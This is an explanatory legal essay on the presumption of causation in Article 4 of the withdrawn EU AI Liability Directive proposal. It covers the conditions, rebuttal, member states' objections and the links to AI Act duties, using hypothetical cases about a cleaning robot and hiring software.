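# The presumption of a causal link in Article 4 of the proposed EU AI Liability Directive

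## The problem of proof and the Commission's proposal

The AI Liability Directive was a proposed European Union (EU) law on compensation for damage caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the proposal on 28 September 2022 and withdrew it in October 2025. Article 4 would have required national courts to presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led an AI system to produce a harmful output or fail to produce a required one. The presumption would have been rebuttable, meaning that the defendant could have tried to disprove it.

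The proposal accompanied the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. The AI Act, still a draft in 2022 and now Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets safety and transparency duties for AI but gives an injured person no compensation. The Product Liability Directive, which the EU revised in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if they were not at fault. It does not cover someone whose loss comes from a company's careless use of an AI system that was not defective. That person has to sue under national law and prove fault, which the Commission believed AI would make much harder.

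### Fault, damage and the link between them

According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the staff study behind the proposal, a person who sues over someone's wrongful behaviour must ordinarily prove damage, fault on the defendant's part, and a causal link between the two. Fault here means an act or omission that breaches a duty of care, a standard of conduct that the law sets to prevent damage. The claimant bears the burden of proof, so the claim fails if the court remains unconvinced on any of the three points. A few member states instead presume fault once the claimant has proved the other two points.

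Still, fault claims cover more kinds of defendant and harm than the alternatives. A claimant can bring one against a manufacturer, a service company or a private person, for any harm that national law protects against, including lost profit and discrimination. Strict liability is easier to prove because the claimant need only show that a risk for which the defendant is responsible has materialised, not that anyone was at fault. But national laws mostly reserve it for particular dangers such as motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants. After a road accident, a victim may have several claims at once: a fault claim against the driver, a strict liability claim against the vehicle's owner and, if the car had a defect, a product liability claim against its manufacturer.

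Recital 3 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains why causation is harder to prove when an AI system stands between a person's conduct and the damage (recitals are the numbered reasons at the head of an EU law). The claimant must prove two links, one from the person's fault to the system's output and another from the output to the damage. Suppose a delivery company ignores the operating instructions for its robot, and the robot knocks over a pedestrian. The pedestrian can fairly easily show that the robot's movement caused the injury. To win, though, the pedestrian must also show that the robot moved as it did because the company ignored the instructions, which depends on how the robot works internally. The Commission thought the link between fault and output could be excessively difficult or even impossible to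 prove, since some AI systems are opaque and complex and act with a degree of autonomy.

The difficulty of proof arises with only some software. The European Commission had in mind systems such as mobile robots that learn from data and move among people. A program that follows written if-then rules makes proof no harder for a victim than other programs do, and the Commission saw no need for new legal rules for such programs.

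Article 4 would have presumed only the first link, leaving the claimant to prove the second. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) called this division artificial, arguing that it wrongly assumes people can more easily see how a system's behaviour caused an accident than why the system behaved that way. If a car with a self-driving mode leaves the road in a bend and hits a parked vehicle, a component may have failed, or the driver may have switched the mode off or ignored a warning to take the wheel. If the court treats the whole car as the AI system, the second link is obvious, and the defendant is close to strictly liable. If the court asks what the automated part contributed, the claimant has to reconstruct the entire chain of events before the presumption is of any use. The objection is strong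 where a human and a machine share a task, but much weaker for the delivery robot, which nobody was steering.

### Why a rebuttable presumption

National laws already have several ways to help claimants who cannot obtain the evidence, and the Commission could choose from four. A rebuttable presumption is the mildest: once the claimant has met certain conditions, the court takes the disputed fact as true unless the defendant disproves it. An irrebuttable presumption does not allow the defendant to disprove the fact. A reversal of the burden of proof requires less of the claimant, because the defendant must disprove the fact from the outset. Strict liability makes fault irrelevant, and the Commission considered combining it with compulsory insurance.

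The European Commission chose a rebuttable presumption as "the least interventionist tool". Such presumptions are common in national law, so the Commission expected them to fit in easily. It argued that reversing the burden of proof would expose those who supply and use AI to higher liability risks and could slow innovation. Businesses had also reacted negatively in consultation to a reversal and an irrebuttable presumption.

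Strict liability was the harder question because Parliament had asked for it. In October 2020, Parliament adopted a resolution requesting a law that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the legislative database Parltrack. The Commission compared three packages. The first eased the burden of proof, the second also added strict liability and insurance for AI uses with a particular risk profile, and the third eased the burden of proof immediately but left strict liability to a later review. The third scored highest on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence and proportionality overall.

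The Commission said it was waiting because AI products able to endanger the life, health or property of the public were not yet widely on sale. It also pointed to differences between national legal traditions. The review would have been due five years after the end of the transposition period, the two years member states would have had to write the directive into national law. The Commission could therefore have taken about seven years from the directive's entry into force to report on whether Europe needed strict liability for AI.

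### What the directive would have covered

The proposal covered non-contractual, fault-based civil claims for damage caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce an output it should have produced. It excluded criminal liability and EU rules on liability in transport. Individuals and companies could have claimed, as could heirs, insurers who had taken over a victim's rights, and bodies acting for groups of victims. Apart from its presumptions, the directive would have left each country to define fault and decide which losses deserve compensation.

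The proposed directive was also a minimum harmonisation measure, so member states could have kept or adopted rules more favourable to claimants. A country that already reversed the burden of proof or imposed strict liability could have continued to do so.

Under recital 15, the directive did not need to cover cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then acted on it, because the damage could be traced to the human act in the usual way. Belgium objected to this exclusion in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a collection of written comments from fourteen member states. Taking the point from the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, it argued that many important decisions pass through human review, so a company could escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommended. The objection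 is sound, because an employee who approves every recommendation unread adds a human act to the causal chain without making the machine any easier to understand.

### The evidence for acting

The Commission held an open consultation from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022 and received 233 responses, from 21 member states and from outside the EU. Most respondents agreed that the burden of proof, legal uncertainty and diverging national laws were problems and wanted the EU to act, but they disagreed about the remedy. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both an easier burden of proof and strict liability with compulsory insurance. Most business respondents thought strict liability disproportionate. They were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, particularly the smaller firms, provided the burden did not shift completely.

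Article 4 was close to that business position. The European Commission acknowledged in the same document that respondents other than larger businesses preferred a mixed regime, with strict liability for certain AI technologies and easier proof of fault for the rest. Since anyone may answer an open consultation, the 233 replies show what interested parties wanted but are little evidence of how many people in Europe agreed with them.

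The Commission's second piece of evidence was a 2020 survey of European enterprises by the polling company Ipsos. Liability ranked among the top three barriers to using AI. Among companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so, 43% cited it, more than any other external obstacle. This is evidence that firms worried about liability, but not that victims were failing in court. Nor does it clearly support a particular policy, because a company afraid of lawsuits may welcome clearer rules and still dislike a rule that makes the lawsuits easier to win.

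In a study, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that harmonised liability rules would raise the production value of the relevant cross-border trade by 5 to 7% compared with doing nothing. From this, the Commission projected that the EU's AI market would be worth an additional EUR 500 million to 1.1 billion in 2025. Nearly all of the gain was expected to come from lower legal and compliance costs as firms faced fewer differences between countries, but minimum harmonisation would have allowed many of those differences to continue.

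The European Commission conceded that no court had yet dealt with the problem it wanted to solve, and explained that most of the AI systems in question were not on the market. It illustrated the difficulties with case scenarios instead of actual cases.

Parliament's internal market committee criticised this gap when it adopted an opinion against the directive on 20 May 2025, by 32 votes to 15 according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Its complaints, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*, included the absence of market data and the Commission's reliance on hypothetical scenarios. The Commission had itself admitted as much. But the lack of cases is weak evidence either way, since one would expect it both if existing law were working adequately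 and if victims had not sued because they thought they could not prove their claims.

### The case for strict liability

The legal affairs committee, Parliament's lead committee on the file, asked for a second impact assessment. In September 2024 Hacker, in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, found that the Commission had explored the policy options incompletely and cut short its cost-benefit analysis, especially for strict liability. This criticism bears directly on the Commission's choice, because its ranking of the three packages depends on its estimate of what strict liability would cost and achieve. The law firm Linklaters reports in its commentary *Tackling AI liability* that Hacker considered strict liability with a cap on compensation to be one of the neglected options. A cap would have answered part of the business objection, since a company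 can insure a limited exposure more easily than an open-ended one.

Hacker also wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks, and eventually all software. He proposed a regulation instead of a directive, because a regulation applies directly in every member state and leaves less room for national differences.

Bertolini started from the position of a claimant's lawyer deciding whether to use Article 4. The claimant would have to prove a breach of duty and the link from output to damage, and would receive in return a presumption that the defendant could still rebut. Because the burden was certain and the benefit uncertain, lawyers would turn to whatever national rule served them better. Something similar had happened with the old Product Liability Directive. In data from a 2018 evaluation that Bertolini cited, claimants relied on national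 contract or tort law in 20% of the cases where the directive could have applied.

Bertolini instead proposed a strict liability law for high-risk AI systems, the class that carries the AI Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. The victim would claim against a single party, the one that controls the system and profits from it. That party would pay, recover what it could from its suppliers, and spread the remaining cost through insurance and prices. It would have almost no defences. Damages would not be capped, because a limit of two million euros might be far too high for a smart-home device and far too low for a pile-up involving a driverless car.

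Bertolini ranked adopting the draft unchanged last of four options, even below withdrawing it. Withdrawal would leave each country to make its own rules, as Germany had already begun to do with its law on automated driving. The draft would produce much the same fragmentation and, once adopted, would hinder better legislation. The study is less convincing on where strict liability should begin. Bertolini warned that courts might disagree about which systems count as high-risk. Such uncertainty would be more serious under strict liability, where the classification alone could decide who pays.

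### The case for no directive

France argued that its law did not need the proposed changes, because French judges can already order a party to hand over evidence and presume a causal link between fault and damage. In its comments to the Council of the European Union, France added that victims could rely on the new Product Liability Directive, which covers AI systems without requiring proof of fault. It concluded that legislators should address only clearly identified difficulties, and it saw none here. It also found so many exceptions in the text that the directive might obstruct fair compensation.

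Sweden wanted the presumption deleted because Swedish courts weigh evidence freely and statutory rules of proof conflict with that principle. Czechia feared that a special fault rule for AI would overshadow its own strict liability rules, which are better for victims. The Netherlands liked the idea of a rebuttable presumption but believed the proposed conditions would require Dutch claimants to prove more than before.

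The directive proposed only minimum harmonisation, so member states could have kept national rules that were more generous to claimants. It would mainly have helped claimants in countries whose courts are less willing than French courts to infer causation, and the Commission never showed how many such claimants there were.

Business respondents to the consultation asked for targeted measures that would not hold back innovation. Members of the internal market committee were blunter when they later debated the file. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted the committee's opinion, said that new legislation "will be detrimental to business", as Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported, and wanted to see the full effect of the Product Liability Directive first. In its opinion, the committee called the proposal redundant now that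 the AI Act and the revised product rules were in place, and warned of predatory litigation.

The charge of redundancy is overstated. *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, lists harms that involve no defective product, such as damage from a badly managed deployment. In such cases, a claim against a careless company still depends on national fault law. The narrower argument that the EU should first see how its new rules worked was stronger. The Commission had used the same argument in 2022 to postpone strict liability.

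### Withdrawal

Work on the proposal had paused while the EU finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission circulated a version with updated references, but by then the proposal had little support among governments. France recalled that at a working group on 17 May 2024 a majority of member states had expressed major reservations about continuing the negotiations, and in October it again asked that they not resume. Croatia, however, accepted the presumption as drafted, and Lithuania was willing to keep it in a simpler form. Austria did not object to the presumption as a tool but reported that its national stakeholders found the directive very complicated and the relief for victims minimal.

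On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. According to Bertolini, one reason was the difficulty of getting member states to agree. Parliament's legal affairs committee kept working on the proposal. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official timeline, shows that Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat steering the file as rapporteur, planned a committee vote for January 2026 and a vote of the full Parliament for February, but neither vote took place. The formal withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025, and on 3 December the committee rejected a proposal to take the Commission to court over it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

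## The three conditions and the defendant's rebuttal

In a hypothetical case, a cleaning firm runs a floor-cleaning robot in a shopping centre. The instructions require the firm to wipe the camera every day so that the robot can detect people, but nobody has done so for twelve days. The robot fails to stop for a pedestrian, who falls and breaks an ankle. The pedestrian can describe the accident but cannot explain why the robot failed to stop. The camera may have been too dirty to show anyone in the way, or the software may have misread a clear picture, in which case the firm's carelessness made no difference.

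Under Article 4(1) of the European Commission's proposal, the court would have had to presume that the firm's neglect led to the robot's failure to stop, provided the case met three conditions. The firm must have breached a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage (condition a). It must be reasonably likely that the breach influenced what the robot did (condition b). And the pedestrian must prove that the failure to stop caused the injury (condition c). Other paragraphs added tests for particular systems and users; this section assumes that the robot case passes them.

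### A breach of a protective duty

The pedestrian must identify a legal duty that required the firm to follow the instruction manual, because the manual itself is not law. The AI Act imposes such a duty for some systems. For the rest, the pedestrian can rely on the general duty to behave as a reasonable person would, which, according to recital 24, exists in some form in every national liability system. The pedestrian can then argue that a reasonable firm cleans a safety camera when instructed to. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, read the draft's definition of a duty of care as covering duties developed by judges as well as those in statutes, because causation is just as hard to prove in either case.

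A cleaner's failure to clean the camera could be enough to meet condition (a), even if the firm's managers didn't know the camera was dirty, because the condition also covers the fault of anyone for whose behaviour the defendant is responsible. Member states could still have required negligence as well as a breach, since the draft left the other elements of fault to them. If the firm had disobeyed a court order to disclose its maintenance records, the court could have presumed the breach.

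The breached duty also had to be "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". Under Recital 22, ignoring instructions meant to prevent harm to people meets this requirement in a claim for physical injury, but a provider's failure to file documents with an authority does not. The camera instruction should therefore qualify. A ban on noisy machines after ten at night would not, even if obeying it would have kept the robot in its cupboard.

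In the Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024), Belgium objected that its own law has no such requirement. Under Belgian law, breaking a legal rule is in principle a fault, and anyone harmed by it can claim, whether or not the rule was meant to protect them. Belgium feared that victims whom a rule was not meant to protect would get no compensation. But the requirement limited only the presumption. A Belgian victim of the night-time robot could still have sued under Belgian law, but would have had to prove causation in the ordinary way, without help from the directive.

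France expected that courts would find it very difficult to assess a rule's purpose, and feared long arguments about its theoretical aim. In the robot case, for example, the manual might list the daily wipe under routine maintenance, next to emptying the water tank. The firm could then say that the instruction protects the lens and that any benefit to pedestrians is indirect. The pedestrian would have to argue about why the manual included the instruction before the court considered how the dirt affected the robot.

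Both governments also noticed that condition (a) appeared to define fault, although recital 10 stated that the directive would not harmonise that definition. Article 1 largely resolved the conflict by preserving national definitions of fault except where Articles 3 and 4 provided otherwise. The narrower definition in condition (a) would have applied when a claimant sought the presumption, and national law would have determined fault for every other purpose.

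### A reasonably likely influence

Even a breach of a safety rule may be unrelated to the accident. If the robot was reversing when it hit the pedestrian and its only camera faces forwards, the failure to clean the camera had no bearing on the collision. Condition (b) would have excluded such cases from the presumption by requiring that the fault was "reasonably likely", in the circumstances, to have influenced the output.

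Recital 25 gives the example of a duty to keep an AI system within a certain area. If the damage happens outside that area, a court can consider it reasonably likely that the breach influenced the system's output. Failing to register with an authority or file certain documents cannot meet this test, even where the duty applies expressly to AI. *AI Liability* (Kullas and Harta, 2024), an analysis for the German think tank cep, cited these examples as the sort of guidance the article's other vague terms needed.

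In the robot case, the pedestrian could show that the robot uses its camera to detect people, that the building is dusty, and that the robot did not slow down. The pedestrian would not need to explain how the software processes images. Hacker acknowledged that harder cases might still require an expert.

The draft left some doubt about who had to establish the likelihood. Conditions (a) and (c) refer to what the claimant has demonstrated, whereas condition (b) requires that the influence "can be considered reasonably likely", without mentioning the claimant. Hacker inferred that member states could have required courts to investigate the point on their own initiative. The Netherlands assumed that the claimant had to prove all three conditions. Hacker's reading fits the wording better, though a claimant who brought no evidence on the point would be taking a considerable risk.

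Condition (b) overlaps considerably with the presumption, since both concern the effect of the fault on the output. A claimant with no evidence of that effect would not have received the presumption. But for condition (b), the pedestrian only has to show that the fault likely influenced the output, not that the robot would have stopped if the camera had been clean. Dirt may have made the picture worse without being the reason the robot kept going.

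The threshold would have fallen further in some countries than in others, because the draft did not harmonise the standard of proof for the rest of the claim. Croatia told the Council of the European Union that proof of a mere probability does not establish causation in its courts, so a Croatian claimant who could show only a reasonable likelihood would have benefited considerably. The benefit would have been smaller in Ireland, where civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities. The benefit would also have depended on the type of fault. A dirty lens is obviously connected to a failure to detect someone, but a claimant who suspects a flaw in a developer's training data may struggle to show even a likely influence.

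### From the output to the injury

Condition (c) concerns the second causal link, here from the missing stop command to the broken ankle. Security footage shows the collision, and hospital records show the fracture.

Hacker expected this to be the easiest condition to prove, because the damage directly affects claimants and their property, and proving that an AI system's output caused it is generally no harder than proving that another machine did. In Hacker's example, a bank's face-recognition system wrongly identifies a client as a robber and triggers an automatic freeze of the client's assets. The client misses payments, incurs penalties and is evicted. The bank's records will show that the identification led to the freeze, whatever went wrong inside the system.

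The Netherlands thought the condition would be extremely difficult to meet, and gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair as an obstacle, or it may have recognised the chair but a defect in the steering mechanism prevented the machine from avoiding it. The AI system failed to produce an output only in the first case. The cleaning robot poses the same problem, because its brakes may have failed after it issued a stop command, and the pedestrian knows only that the robot caused the injury, not which part of it was responsible.

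Bertolini has a similar doubt about where the AI system ends and the rest of a car begins. Hacker's optimism is more justified for software whose decisions are recorded outside the system, as at the bank, than for robots. The Dutch government proposed extending the presumption to the whole link between the defendant's fault and the damage. The pedestrian would then not have had to investigate the brakes, but a firm that had neglected only the camera would also have had to disprove its responsibility for a mechanical failure.

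The firm would probably hold the evidence about the brakes. Austria asked whether claimants could use the directive's disclosure procedure only to prove fault, or also to prove conditions (b) and (c). The question mattered because the draft's penalty for refusing disclosure was a presumed breach of duty, which applied only to condition (a). A firm that withheld the brake data would therefore not automatically have lost on condition (c).

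Czechia could not see why claimants had to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage in order to benefit from a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the output. The criticism is logically fair, since a pedestrian's broken ankle is not evidence that the robot's camera was dirty. In practice, though, the condition added little to the claimant's task, because even with the presumption the pedestrian would have to prove that the robot's failure caused the injury. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum likewise notes that the claimant "still has to prove" that the AI system gave rise to the damage.

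### When a person acts on the system's advice

Suppose instead that the robot halts, sends an attendant the message "path clear", and waits. The attendant presses a button and the robot drives into the pedestrian. If the robot only gave advice and the attendant made the decision, recital 15 would have put the claim outside the directive.

Hacker and Belgium saw a risk of rubber-stamping, but Kullas and Harta found some merit in the exclusion, because people remain responsible for their own decisions and a developer can release an imperfect advisory system and improve it with users' feedback. However, Kullas and Harta also cited research showing that people sometimes trust AI recommendations too much, in which case the difference between advising and deciding is only semantic.

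A December 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice shows that judges could have read recital 15 narrowly. It concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that produced scores but left the loan decisions to banks. Data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the court treated the scoring itself as such a decision because it played a "determining role" in what the banks did. If judges had applied the same test to the AI Liability Directive, a provider could not have escaped by writing into its contracts that users must treat the output as mere information. The result would have depended on whether users really checked the output or simply accepted it every time. The judgment interpreted a different law, so no court would have been bound to apply its test to the directive.

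Hacker also objected to Recital 15, which suggests that mistakes by people who supervise an AI system need no presumption because they are ordinary human mistakes. But there are few settled standards for proper oversight, so it may be just as hard to prove that better oversight would have prevented the damage. Read literally, the recital would also have made the draft's references to deployers' oversight duties largely pointless.

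### How the defendant could rebut the presumption

If the pedestrian's case met all three conditions, the court would have to presume that the dirty camera led to the failure to stop. Under Article 4(7), the firm could rebut this presumption. According to recital 30, it could do so "in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage".

The firm would probably start with the robot's logs. Suppose the camera's images from the last two seconds before the collision all show the pedestrian sharp and well lit. The dirt did not hide the pedestrian, so cleaning the camera would not have prevented the collision. The presumption then fails unless the pedestrian can offer another explanation, for instance that twelve days of blurred images had corrupted the robot's map of the building. Without the presumption, the pedestrian would need to prove the causal link, find some other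 fault by the firm, or sue the manufacturer over a defect in the software.

If the images show only a grey smear, the firm cannot rebut the presumption, but the pedestrian hardly needs it because the images are already good evidence of the causal link. The presumption matters most if the robot kept no images or if the experts cannot agree on what the images mean. The pedestrian would lose an ordinary fault claim because of that uncertainty, but under Article 4 the firm would have lost. The rule would have given firms a reason to keep good logs, although logs can also be used as evidence against them.

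The draft did not specify how convincing the rebuttal had to be. Recital 30, taken literally, is demanding, because it is harder to show that a fault *could not* have caused the damage than that it probably did not. But the words "in particular" leave room for other kinds of rebuttal. National courts would also have continued to apply their own standards of proof to much of the case, so the same evidence might have satisfied a judge in one country and not in another.

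Hacker wanted to rule out the defence that a perfectly developed system might have made the same mistake. A defendant can always raise it, because almost every machine-learning model makes some mistakes. In the bank example, only 25% of the images used to train the face-recognition system showed women, and the system misidentified a woman. Its developer could answer that a system trained on a balanced set might have misidentified her too. If courts accepted this defence, the presumption would be worthless in every case involving machine learning. A firm should have to produce evidence about the particular error, as the cleaning firm does when it produces the images.

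Other defendants would have found rebuttal too easy. Suppose the firm cleaned the camera, but its attendant, who was supposed to watch the robot and press an emergency button, was looking at a phone. The robot would not have stopped by itself even if the attendant had been watching. The attendant's fault came after the output and could not have influenced it, so the firm rebuts the presumption at once. Both Belgium and Hacker pointed out this flaw. The pedestrian needs to show that an attentive person would have prevented the injury, and the draft contained no presumption about that.

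Hacker thought it far-fetched that earlier oversight would have exposed the problem and led someone to correct the system. This is less far-fetched if the robot had nearly hit several people that week, because a careful attendant would have taken it out of service and the fatal output would never have occurred. Hacker accepts similar reasoning for a consumer who uses a self-driving mode in unsuitable conditions, because without that fault the car would not have been there to produce the output. The presumption could therefore have survived rebuttal for some failures of supervision, but not for a single moment of inattention.

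### Whether the burden of proof was reversed

France told the Council of the European Union that Article 4 would shift the burden of proof from the claimant to the defendant, who would have to disprove the causal link. The European Commission insisted that the proposal did not reverse the burden of proof. Hacker, who broadly supported making proof easier, nevertheless called the rule a reversal.

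The disagreement is partly about how much of the claim to consider. France was right about the link between the dirty camera and the failure to stop, because once the pedestrian has met the conditions, the firm must disprove that link and loses on that point if the evidence is inconclusive. But the pedestrian must still prove fault, damage and the link from the output to the injury, so the Commission was right about the claim as a whole.

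Croatian law reverses the burden of proof more broadly than Article 4. It presumes a lack of due care, so the person who caused the damage must prove that they were not at fault. A separate rule presumes that damage connected with a dangerous thing or activity was caused by it. Croatia considered this rule very similar to Article 4 and supported the draft for that reason. However, the comparison makes the draft look more favourable to victims than it is, because the Croatian rule belongs to a strict liability regime, in which the victim does not have to prove fault.

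EU discrimination law also shifts the burden of proof. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must show that there was none. Czechia asked how Article 4 would apply in such cases and whether they counted as fault claims. The draft did not specifically address either question, although it allowed claimants to keep using more favourable national rules.

Italy was willing to keep the presumption as long as it did not become a veiled form of strict liability, and wanted claimants first to make concrete attempts to prove the causal link. Its fear seems misplaced, because a firm that had cleaned its robot's camera every day and breached no other duty would have owed nothing under Article 4, regardless of how the robot behaved. Requiring prior attempts would also have added a fourth condition, when Lithuania already wanted fewer conditions and more discretion for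 the court, Czechia wanted the article considerably simplified, and Finland found it very difficult to understand.

The Netherlands objected that defendants would have ample opportunity to prolong a case by disputing whether the presumption applied. The cleaning firm could contest the purpose of the camera instruction, then the likely effect of the dirt, and then whether the software or the brakes had failed. The pedestrian might need an expert for two of those disputes and would have to win all three before the firm had to disprove anything.

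## Breaches of the AI Act as proof of fault

For most AI systems, a claimant could have met condition (a) by proving a breach of any duty of care meant to prevent the damage, such as the cleaning firm's duty to keep its robot's camera clean. For high-risk systems, paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 4 tied the condition to the AI Act. The European Commission expected this to help enforce the Act, since a company that ignored its duties under the Act would also have been easier to sue.

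The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Suppose an employer lets such software reject applicants without human review. It rejects an engineer with a Brazilian degree, who loses several months' wages. The company that developed the software is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The engineer could sue either, but would have to prove different things against each.

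### The five breaches by a provider

Under Article 4(2), the engineer could have met condition (a) against the developer only by showing a breach of at least one of five duties:

1. If the developer trained the system on data, the training, validation and testing data had to meet the AI Act's quality criteria. The engineer might show that the training data contained almost no foreign degrees.
2. The system's design had to meet the AI Act's transparency requirements. A score that comes with no explanation of what it measures might breach them.
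3. The design had to let people oversee the system effectively while it was in use. Software that gives the employer no way to stop or reverse a rejection might fail this test.
4. The system had to reach a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity appropriate to its purpose. Software that misreads Portuguese course titles may be too inaccurate for international recruitment.
5. If the system did not comply with the AI Act's requirements, the developer had to correct it immediately or, where appropriate, withdraw or recall it. A developer that learned of the problem in January and left it for the autumn release would be in breach.

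In deciding whether the developer had complied, the court had to take into account the developer's risk management system, the continuous process by which a provider identifies and reduces an AI system's risks. Recital 26 presents this as a response to the difficulty of proving a provider's breach. If the developer's own tests had shown that the software marked down foreign degrees, and the developer had decided against buying better data, the engineer could use that decision as evidence. But risk management records would also help a developer that had found the problem, retrained the software and tested it again, and the engineer would need access to the records to use them.

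### What the list left out

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and to build in logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, but neither duty was on the list. The duty to have a risk management system was not listed either, although a court could have considered the lack of such a system when judging the five listed duties. If the developer had never built in logging, the engineer could not have used that breach to meet condition (a).

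The omission makes some sense, because a missing log does not cause software to reject anyone. But it does make the rejection harder to explain, which is the problem Article 4 was meant to solve. The engineer would have had to prove a different breach with less evidence. The missing log would have helped the engineer only by making it hard for the developer to argue, under Article 4(4), that the engineer had enough evidence to prove causation without the presumption.

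In its comments to the Council of the European Union, Belgium asked whether a claimant who proved some other fault by a provider would lose the presumption. The words "only where" in Article 4(2) mean that the claimant would have lost it and been left with an ordinary fault claim under national law. Czechia doubted that this was appropriate, since the draft did not restrict the relevant duties for lower-risk systems. A developer's ordinary carelessness could therefore have supported the presumption for software that sorted holiday photographs, but not for software that sorted job applicants.

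In recital 26, the European Commission justified the restriction by noting that the AI Act fully harmonises the requirements for high-risk systems. If courts could base the presumption on additional national duties, providers might in effect have had to meet different design standards in different countries. This is a reason to exclude national design rules, but it does not explain why the list omitted some of the AI Act's own duties.

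### The open list for deployers

Under Article 4(3), the engineer could establish the employer's fault by proving either of two breaches. The first was failing to use or monitor the software according to its instructions or, where appropriate, to suspend or interrupt its use. The second was feeding the software input data that the employer controlled but that was irrelevant to the system's purpose. For example, the employer might have given hiring software the applicants' shopping records.

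For deployers, the draft said that condition (a) would be met "where" the claimant proved one of these breaches, not "only where". Belgium asked whether other faults by a deployer could therefore count as well, and why the draft treated providers differently. Under recital 26, a deployer could also be at fault for breaching other duties of care under EU or national law. Providers were treated differently because the AI Act leaves room for additional national duties on deployers. Recital 24 gives the example of a duty to choose an AI system with particular characteristics for a task. The engineer might argue that a reasonable employer would not recruit internationally with software designed for graduates of local universities.

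France nevertheless told the Council of the European Union that both lists were exhaustive. The recital contradicts this for deployers, but a recital only guides the interpretation of a law. A sentence in Article 4 would have settled the matter.

The missing "only" also meant that proof of a listed breach was enough to meet condition (a) against a deployer. The engineer would not have had to show separately that the breached duty was directly intended to prevent this kind of damage. Against a provider, a listed breach was necessary but not clearly sufficient. A developer with poor cybersecurity could still have argued that the cybersecurity duty was meant to keep out hackers, not to protect applicants' wages.

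### Whether a breach was enough

Czechia also noticed that condition (a) required a fault consisting in a breach, whereas Article 4(2) mentioned only a failure to comply. It asked whether the claimant would have to prove fault as well as the breach.

The draft did not directly address whether a breach of the AI Act was enough to prove fault. Recital 26 says that a provider's fault "is established only through" a breach of the listed requirements. This could mean that a breach is fault by itself, or that it is necessary but not sufficient. The second reading fits better with the rest of the draft, which let member states require negligence as well, although their courts might readily have inferred negligence from the breach of a safety duty. In Belgium, the breach alone would probably have been enough to prove fault.

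The wording of Article 4(3) suggests that a breach alone would have been enough for the presumption against the employer, although national law could have required more for the claim to succeed.

### From a disclosure order to a presumed causal link

The engineer is unlikely to know what was in the training data. Under Article 3, a court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose relevant evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. The engineer could have applied before suing if the company had refused a request for the evidence, but would have needed enough facts to make a claim plausible. Under recital 17, this refusal would not have triggered any presumption.

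Suppose the engineer sues the developer, and the court orders the developer to disclose records showing which degrees the training data included. The order would have been limited to what was necessary and proportionate, and the court could have restricted who saw any trade secrets. If the developer ignored the order, Article 3(5) would have required the court to presume the breach that the evidence was meant to prove, here a breach of the duty to use suitable training data. The developer could have rebutted this presumption with evidence that the data met the criteria.

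If the developer failed to rebut the presumption of breach, the presumed breach would have met condition (a). The engineer would still have had to meet conditions (b) and (c) before the court applied a second presumption, that the data led to the rejection. The developer could have tried to rebut that too, for instance by showing that the software rejected the engineer for lacking a required licence.

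Taken literally, Article 4(2) would have broken this sequence by excluding presumed breaches. Condition (a) accepted a breach that the claimant had demonstrated or the court had presumed, but under Article 4(2) the condition was met against a provider only where the claimant had "demonstrated" the breach.

The literal reading is unlikely to be right. Article 3(5) specifically mentions the breaches in Article 4(2), so the European Commission must have expected courts to presume them. The Commission also says in its explanatory memorandum that a court can presume fault when a defendant disobeys a disclosure order. A few extra words in Article 4(2) would have removed the doubt, but the Commission did not add them when it updated the text in 2024. Article 4(3) also required the claimant to prove the breach, but this mattered less because its list was not exclusive, so a presumed breach could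 still have met the general condition.

The procedure had other gaps. Austria told the Council of the European Union that Article 3(5) seemed to apply only to orders made after a claimant had sued. On that reading, a developer that disobeyed an earlier order would not have faced the presumption, and the engineer would have had to obtain a second order during the lawsuit. If the engineer sued only the employer, the court could have ordered the developer to hand over evidence once proportionate attempts to get it from the employer had failed, but the developer's refusal would not have created a presumption against the employer.

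The presumption also covered only evidence that the defendant had "at its disposal". A developer that withheld its logs could have been presumed in breach, but one that had unlawfully kept no logs had none to withhold. This is hard to reconcile with recital 16, which says the disclosure rules should encourage companies to keep the records the AI Act requires.

Several governments thought Article 3 already went too far. The Netherlands wanted judges to be free to draw whatever conclusion they considered appropriate from a refusal to disclose evidence. Finland strongly opposed any disclosure procedure before a lawsuit, and Italy feared more unfounded claims. The Dutch proposal would have suited judges who weigh evidence freely, but it would have made the consequences of refusing less predictable, so companies would have had less reason to comply.

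### The July 2024 update and the duty to monitor

The European Commission's July 2024 update adapted the draft to the final AI Act. Most of the changes to Article 4 updated article numbers and renamed "users" as "deployers". The list of five breaches by providers stayed the same in substance.

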